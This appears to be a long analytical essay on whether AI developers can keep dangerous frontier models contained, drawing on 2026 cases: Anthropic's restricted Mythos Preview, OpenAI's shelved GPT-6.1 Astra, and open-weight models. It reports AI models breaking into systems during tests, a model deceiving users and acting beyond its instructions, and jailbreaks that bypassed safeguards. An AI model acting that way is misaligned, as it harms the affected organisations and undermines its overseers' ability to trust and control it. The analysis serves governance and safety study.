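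The dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking ability, as Rozenshtein notes. This does not show that Commerce acted out of spite, but it does show why companies want any power to block a model to include protection against favouritism.

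A state that wants capable systems has the same conflict of interest as the companies. It gains from using a model early, it worries about foreign rivals, and its officials will sometimes see a safety precaution as an obstacle. When Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, its spokesman said the goal was to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). These aims are often compatible, since no government wants its suppliers' models breaking into American companies, but they conflict when the safest course is to leave a useful system switched off.

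The United States faced the same conflict with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated for safety until the mid-1970s. Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics thought it was too lenient with the industry. A separate AI regulator would still depend on politicians who wanted the technology, but it would at least have no contracts of its own to protect.

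### Schneier's case against national controls

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that better institutions would help much. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security), he argues that the danger comes from a general rise in AI capabilities, so banning one model only delays the problem. He expects open models to trail the leading models by less than a year, and points out that ordinary software built around a cheaper model can make up much of the difference. He thinks a real solution would need countries to act together, and he sees no mechanism for that.

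His later essay, Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, is blunter and calls all attempts at control "futile". Most controls apply in one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He expects the industry's money to make even American regulation ineffective. He also thinks restrictions hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on the leading American models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese model. He wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities.

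Schneier is probably right that no American rule can keep hacking ability from spreading worldwide for long, but making a developer contain its own newest model is a different aim. The Hugging Face break-in began in an American company's test. A rule requiring someone to watch such tests and stop them when an alarm goes off would have applied to it, whatever Chinese developers were publishing. A few months' lead is also useful if the box only needs to hold while people test what is inside. Schneier allows that a delay might be useful if societies used the time to decide what to do.

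The evidence on the influence of the industry's money is mixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI testified in April for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. The June order did not include the 14-day limit that some companies wanted, but the government accepted a third of the time it had proposed in its draft.

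Those who think regulation can work mostly want Congress to replace improvised decisions with law. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government means to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and the law guarded against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated the call after losing its models for 18 days, and asked that the rules apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic would benefit from rules that also bind its competitors, but it is at least not asking for the weak rules that Schneier expects, because the government could block Anthropic's own products.

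Schneier complains that American companies restrict their most sophisticated models because they fear the government will otherwise ban them. If he is right, a single irregular order has already changed what several companies are willing to release, before Congress has passed any law on the subject. That also counts against the idea that control is futile.

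## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model and the public one that followed two months later

According to the argument from pressure to release, people who own a valuable system will not keep it locked up for long. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability and offer it only to selected organisations. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for anyone to use.

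### From one day of checks to 50 partners

According to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, the first users were Anthropic's own staff, who began using an early version widely on February 24. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. It had never taken this precaution before, but a day is a short time to examine its most capable model yet.

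Testing then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that such abilities would soon spread to developers who cared less about safety, and that defenders should use them first. Anthropic offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use.

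Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but it eventually wanted customers to use models of that class "at scale", once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's main safety rules therefore did not require the restriction, so the company could lift it without breaking or rewriting them.

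### Restricted release as a middle course

Restricted release falls between a sealed box and a public launch. IAPS calls it "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Partners send requests over the internet to a model that runs on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers, so nobody receives a copy. Anthropic chooses the partners, limits them by contract to cybersecurity work, and can cut them off.

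Anthropic reported that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These results count against the premise that a tight box prevents people from using most of a system's value, at least when a few large organisations can do the task on everyone's behalf. The model's value for drug research or ordinary programming remained unused.

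But each partner also adds a channel between the model and the outside world. The partner's staff become gatekeepers too, because they decide what to ask the model and whether to act on its answers. A company that installs a fix the model wrote for its code has given the model some influence over a working system. Anthropic can check a partner's security before granting access, but it cannot review the model's answers on the partner's behalf.

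More users also mean more ways for outsiders to get in. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for attacks. The risk grows with the number of organisations, as it does with the number of years. If each organisation had an invented 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. This probably understates the problem, because the one known leak came through Anthropic's own supplier rather than a partner.

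The list of users kept growing. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies in the spring, but the White House objected, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. By October it had introduced three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. Anthropic had a sensible reason for each expansion, since attackers can target any organisation with weak defences, but the same reason would apply to further expansions, with no obvious place to stop before the number of users became very large.

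### What changed before June 9

On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On June 2 it repeated that it had "yet to develop" them. A week later, when it launched Fable 5, Anthropic described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a request concerns hacking, most of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Outsiders who did try spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a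 whole category of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

Anthropic had been working on these safeguards for months and says it doubled the number of staff on the problem in the month before launch. Such work can look unfinished until the last tests come back, so the change of position within a week is not damning.

Anthropic also seems to have made its task easier. On June 2 it described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but the ones it launched were deliberately imprecise. They blocked many harmless requests from customers so that the model could come out sooner. The standard for dangerous requests did not obviously fall, but this is hard to judge because the company's April announcement set no measurable standard for the safeguards to meet.

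The new model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the evidence about the underlying model was no more reassuring than before. It is also not clear that rivals forced Anthropic to release a public model. Anthropic still thought it was ahead, since it expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic predicted "very high" demand for Fable 5. It charged $10 for every million tokens (fragments of text) the model reads and $50 for every million it writes, 60% less than the listed prices for Mythos Preview.

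### How large the jump in ability was

Schneier appears to suspect that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that the model finds flaws better than others do. If Anthropic did exaggerate the danger, the case would be weak evidence of whether companies can hold back a dangerous system.

Two days after Fable 5 came out, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, was about three months ahead.

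Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that somebody has already described. Epoch AI partly agrees with Schneier about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

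The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found the model a step up from earlier ones, at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving fast. Anthropic therefore had a real danger to contain, though its lead was temporary because the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after 63 days, less than a third of that time, but still restricted the hacking ability.

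### What waiting cost Anthropic

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons not to wait. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure, including serving customers and training new models, cost $8.95 billion. After all other expenses, the company made an operating loss of $693 million.

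That revenue comes to about $90 million a day. Suppose, as in the earlier sums for OpenAI, that a new leading model adds 10%. Keeping it off the market for 63 days would then cost:

0.10 × $90 million × 63 ≈ $570 million

This is most of the half-year's operating loss, so the company would notice it. The pressure to release also grows with Anthropic's spending commitments. Customers paying by usage supplied 80% of its revenue, and many have no long-term contract, but Anthropic must often pay for computers whether or not it uses them. One equipment lease costs about $125.2 billion over five years, an average of $69 million a day.

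The estimate of $570 million may be too high, because Anthropic might not have had enough computing capacity to serve the public in April. White House officials reportedly worried that it lacked the capacity for its plan to add 70 companies. Anthropic denied this, telling reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But at the June launch, it planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until it had enough capacity. If capacity was also short in April, Anthropic gave up less revenue than estimated by restricting Mythos Preview, and the case is a weaker test of whether a developer will sacrifice revenue for safety.

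Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview. In April, when the company was worth around $380 billion, Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that withholding the model could pay off in the long run. By late May, with the model still restricted, a funding round valued the company at $965 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good advertising for its developer, but investors may also have been paying for the release they expected, in which case a longer restriction would eventually have disappointed them.

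Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, eight days before Fable 5's launch. The timing may reflect pressure to release the model, but it is weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares also has good reason to avoid a disaster with its newest product. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

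Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against its public mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. The requirement gives directors a defence if they hold back a profitable model, but it probably does not oblige them to hold one back, since "balance" leaves them a lot of discretion.

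### An inevitable release, or a useful delay

On one reading, the nine-week restriction only postponed a release that was bound to happen. Anthropic said on the first day that it intended to sell models of this class, it alone judged when the safeguards were ready, and it needed paying customers to fund its heavy spending on computers.

On the other reading, the delay worked because defenders had time to repair their software and the model Anthropic released to the public was safer than the one it had withheld.

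The evidence on repairs is mixed. The companies in Project Glasswing could fix their own code quickly, but much of the internet depends on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance put the share at about 6% for flaws of every severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The company expected many more patches to follow, since maintainers by convention have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. But Fable 5 came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began, so even a maintainer who received a report on the first day would still have had time left to fix the flaw.

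How much this matters depends on Fable 5's safeguards. As long as they hold, the public can't use the model to find the unrepaired flaws, and defenders with access to Mythos 5 keep their advantage after the launch. If they fail, defenders will have had a head start of only nine weeks. Anthropic described the bypass that led the government to intervene in June as minor, which is mildly encouraging, though the company has an interest in saying so.

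Better evidence would help decide between the two readings. Anthropic's internal records could show whether it set a pass mark for the safeguards before seeing the results, and whether it would have moved the launch if they had fallen short. Security researchers could compare when each flaw found through Project Glasswing was repaired with when attackers first tried to exploit it. If most repairs came first, the delay protected people. The clearest evidence would be a model that failed its tests and stayed unreleased despite the lost sales. OpenAI called off a release in September that may be an example.

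For now, the first reading is right about Anthropic's intentions, and the second is at least partly right about the results. The company always meant to sell a model of this class and did so quickly, but it restricted the strongest hacking abilities to approved users. The pressure to release can therefore lead a company to divide a system's abilities and sell the safer ones, a possibility missing from the simple form of the argument.

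Dividing up a system's abilities works when the danger comes from customers' requests. It offers much less protection against a model that does harm on its own initiative, because a filter on hacking requests may not stop a model that starts hacking during a harmless task. The months of restricted access did not settle that question, because Anthropic did not discover any of Claude's break-ins during tests until July. At launch, the company rated the new model's level of misaligned behaviour as low. In the system card for the next version, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents it had since discovered.

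## OpenAI's shelved Astra model: can a developer decide not to release?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. This is the closest any case has come to showing that a developer can build a valuable system and then decide not to release it. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation may have amounted to only a short delay.

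### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI had already slowed down several times that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using online tools, then decided case by case which work could resume. On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for models with dangerous abilities.

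OpenAI described the slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many research jobs involving Astra had to wait until they met stricter security rules. Smaller training runs continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the slowdown was narrower than the word "pause" implies.

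OpenAI released the first Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the critical level for hacking. OpenAI believed new safeguards had reduced the risk enough, and it limited access to the strongest hacking abilities, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

Also in September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, one of which exposed users' images.

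### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

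The model's faults were closely related to its selling points. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent agent will finish more tasks, but it is also more likely to ignore restrictions that block it.

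Anthropic could filter out dangerous requests to its Mythos-class model and sell the model's other uses. Filtering requests would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1, which might deceive a user even when the request was harmless, so OpenAI had no set of safe uses to sell separately.

The cancellation also seems to have needed approval from OpenAI's executives, who had allegedly prioritized launch dates over better monitoring a few months earlier. If so, the summer's incidents changed how the company weighed launch dates against warnings.

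But OpenAI's commercial interests also favoured caution. Customers do not want an agent that lies about its work and uses apps without permission, and OpenAI might have had to pay for the damage. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that endangered other people. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny, as state attorneys general were investigating it and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Its safety concerns may still have been sincere, but a company under less scrutiny might have released the model.

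### Refusal or delay

Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1, while Beaumont called the decision a delay. Ray's description fits that model, but "delay" fits OpenAI's plans, because customers who had expected a new Astra model in October got one in November, after waiting at most two months and perhaps only a few weeks.

A short delay can still be a success if the box is only a place for testing. That depends on whether OpenAI fixed the model or relaxed its standard. Two months is plausibly long enough to redo the last stages of training, so OpenAI could have made GPT-6.2 more honest. It could also have accepted similar behaviour because it had better monitoring or was unwilling to miss another launch.

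On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company described new safeguards for each stage of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

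These rules are a clear improvement on August's 30-minute rule. But they mostly improve the box, which does not make the model inside more honest. To show that releasing GPT-6.2 was justified, OpenAI would need to compare both models on the same tests of deception and unauthorised action, against a pass mark it had set before seeing the results. Outsiders can't check a description such as "high levels" of deception.

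OpenAI has deactivated one dangerous model, the research prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in (Fortune, 2026), but that model was not a product. OpenAI did give up a product, GPT-6.1, but only until the replacement was ready. Neither decision shows that OpenAI would permanently give up a model it wanted to sell.

### What a few weeks cost OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year had barely changed in the two months to the end of November, according to Fortune's article on its stagnating growth. OpenAI disputes this and says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which means it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned.

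If a new leading model again adds $13.7 million a day, a delay of six weeks would cost:

42 × $13.7 million ≈ $575 million

OpenAI lost about that much every five days in the third quarter. The true cost may have been lower, because customers already had new models to buy. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old when OpenAI cancelled its successor, and two other models had come out the week before. But revenue was flat that autumn, which could mean that some customers went to a rival, though many other things could explain it.

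The precautions also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much cheaper. Experts told Fortune (2026) that its computing probably cost $4 million to $15 million, less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue.

These sums suggest that even a company with huge losses can afford a short delay. A permanent refusal would be far more expensive, because its cost grows as rivals improve. If OpenAI stopped releasing stronger models and lost a fifth (an invented figure) of its revenue each year as a result, its revenue would fall from $50 billion to about $26 billion in three years. Investors who cover the losses because they expect growth would probably stop paying well before then. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is therefore good evidence that a developer can resist the pressure to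 release for a few weeks, but not that it could do so for years.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

By November, many employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI thought a much longer refusal might be necessary. On November 24, Mills reported that they no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills's sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training models altogether.

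Mills's sources were a small part of either company's staff, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But the sources had knowledge that outsiders lack, and OpenAI has published figures that support part of their account. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) gives the scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model.

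By this measure, the unreleased model is ahead of GPT-6.2 by 0.03, while GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5 by 0.08. But the size of a drop in perplexity doesn't reliably predict what new abilities a model will gain. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what abilities will appear at slightly lower scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

Researchers told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. In public, the executives say the opposite. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek. The record doesn't completely support either side, because OpenAI's executives did give up a launch, but it was one the company could easily do without, and the employees were worried about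 models that would be much harder to give up.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company specified a result that would make it withhold a model permanently.

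Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Under one version of this idea, the companies would instead sell narrower products for business, science and mathematics. This would satisfy the safety worries of people who think the main danger comes from customers. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

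### Internal deployment as partial release

A model deployed only internally is hardly boxed, even though it has no customers. In October, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code output per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

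These engineers are gatekeepers, but they have too much code to check. If they could check code ten times as fast as they wrote it in 2024, and did nothing else all day, they could check 10 of every 45 lines, or about 22%. The company would have to rely on automatic tests and other models for the rest. Code written inside an AI company also ends up in products the public uses, so a model that nobody outside the company can buy may still affect millions of people.

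The model's role in research may matter more. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised Claude's work. But a model that leads research can influence how the company trains and monitors later models, which no customer could enable it to do. Sotala's route, in which people simply follow a confined AI's advice, therefore looks much less hypothetical.

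Internal deployment has advantages. The company knows every user, strangers can't spend months looking for a way round the model's safeguards, and the company can switch the model off without breaking a contract. But the model works close to the company's most sensitive systems, including the monitors meant to detect its misbehaviour. Outsiders also have fewer chances to find faults, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

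Both companies have begun to treat internal use as a danger in itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a critical model, whatever the company's plans for release, and since August 7 OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. But the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandbox containment as the safeguard for research, and alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour as the main safeguards for internal deployment. Staff therefore loosen the box when they start using a model for their own work, which can be long before any public release.

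On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Two weeks is much better than the single day of checks that Mythos Preview received, but it will catch only problems that appear quickly, and Anthropic's earliest known break-in went unnoticed for months.

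The benefits of internal use also complicate the argument from pressure to release. An owner who can use a model for programming and research already gets much of its value, so there is less pressure to sell it, but the owner comes under more pressure to use it internally, especially if they believe rivals are using theirs to build the next model faster.

### Slowing down together

OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to the same standards. If it waits and they do not, it loses customers and the public is no safer. In this collective-action problem, every developer might prefer that they all wait, yet each releases because it expects the others to release.

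OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This clause is reasonable for one company, but if every developer had one, the least careful could lower the standard for all.

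A simple model shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Two developers each choose between waiting for better safeguards and releasing now. These invented numbers show how good each outcome is for the first developer:

| First developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Release | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is that both wait, but waiting alone is the worst. If p is the chance that the rival waits, the first developer does better by waiting when:

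4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

This confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If five rivals each had an independent 90% chance of waiting, there would be only about a 59% chance that all of them waited. In this version of the problem, developers mainly need trustworthy information about one another.

If a developer that releases alone captures most of the market, the 3 in the table becomes a 5. Releasing is then better whatever the rival does, and information no longer helps. Somebody, in practice probably a government, has to lower the payoff from releasing.

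The 2026 proposals differ partly over which version of the problem the companies face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier in August, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

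By November 30, Anthropic had become more cautious. In an essay, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, backed by law, and announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company was acting in advance, not in response to a particular incident.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as confidence in safety grows. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)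 notes that the company did not specify the threshold or how to pass.

The November proposal did not mention government, which would make sense if the problem were one of trust between companies. But in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI accepts that trust may not be enough and supports combining collective action with government measures that "shift incentives". The combination is safer because nobody knows in advance how tempted a rival will be. Government involvement could also help with competition law, under which an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel.

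Any agreement needs a measure that developers can compare. Pachocki proposed perplexity, and published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure, but quotes a METR employee who doubts it is exactly the right one for pacing. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from having models reason at length. OpenAI's scores also come from its private code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Independent evaluators working inside several companies might be able to do so, if their agreements with those companies allowed it.

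A cynic could say that executives call for everyone to slow down so that they don't have to slow down alone. Landymore makes roughly this point by joking that Altman is worried about a technology he is building. Both companies held back some work before any agreement existed, which counts against the cynical view. But those delays lasted weeks, and the companies kept their stronger models for internal use in the meantime.

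A race can also end with one winner. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That would remove the pressure from competitors, but everyone would depend on one company's gatekeepers. An agreement would leave more companies to check one another, though it would not bind developers who refused to join.

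## Open-weight models: what one careful developer's restraint achieves

Sotala argued in a 2016 post that a cautious group may achieve little by containing its AI if another group later frees one of its own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now make it possible to measure how long one developer's restraint makes a difference.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and whoever has a copy of them has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard and switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently, because people can copy and share the files and run them on their own machines.

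The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to decline harmful requests. People who have the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute.

Testers have often not needed to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques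 that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the other testers found similar weaknesses in other open models.

People can still run a downloaded model in their own sandbox, but nobody can make every user do so. Publishing a dangerous model's weights therefore belongs on the branch of Barrett and Baum's tree where no box exists.

### Three months behind, or seven

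How long one company can keep an ability out of public hands depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached the best open models' scores on a general index. On December 3, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. The gap is wider in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the top open model.

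The measures differ partly because the tests require different skills. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. A long attack requires a model to stick to a plan as well as know how to hack, and AISI could not tell which GLM-5.2 lacked. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

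Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public data and by eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Developers of closed models can do this too, so it explains the difference between the two estimates only if developers of open models do it more or gain more from it.

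The measured lag also depends on the date and the choice of index. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and Raschka's figure of 93 days adds the 29 days that had passed since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind when it came out in December 2024, while SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* matches it with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

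These figures probably understate the closed developers' lead because, as Raschka points out, those developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

The hacking figures matter most for testing Sotala's point, because Anthropic withheld that model over its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July while open models have improved. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June for approved users only, and five months later anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests.

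### The odds with several developers

Sotala's point can be put as a formula. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of freeing a dangerous system in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented p of 10%, the chance is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten. The same formula shows how much one developer's restraint achieves:

| Assumption | Five developers | Ten developers |
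|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance | 41% | 65% |
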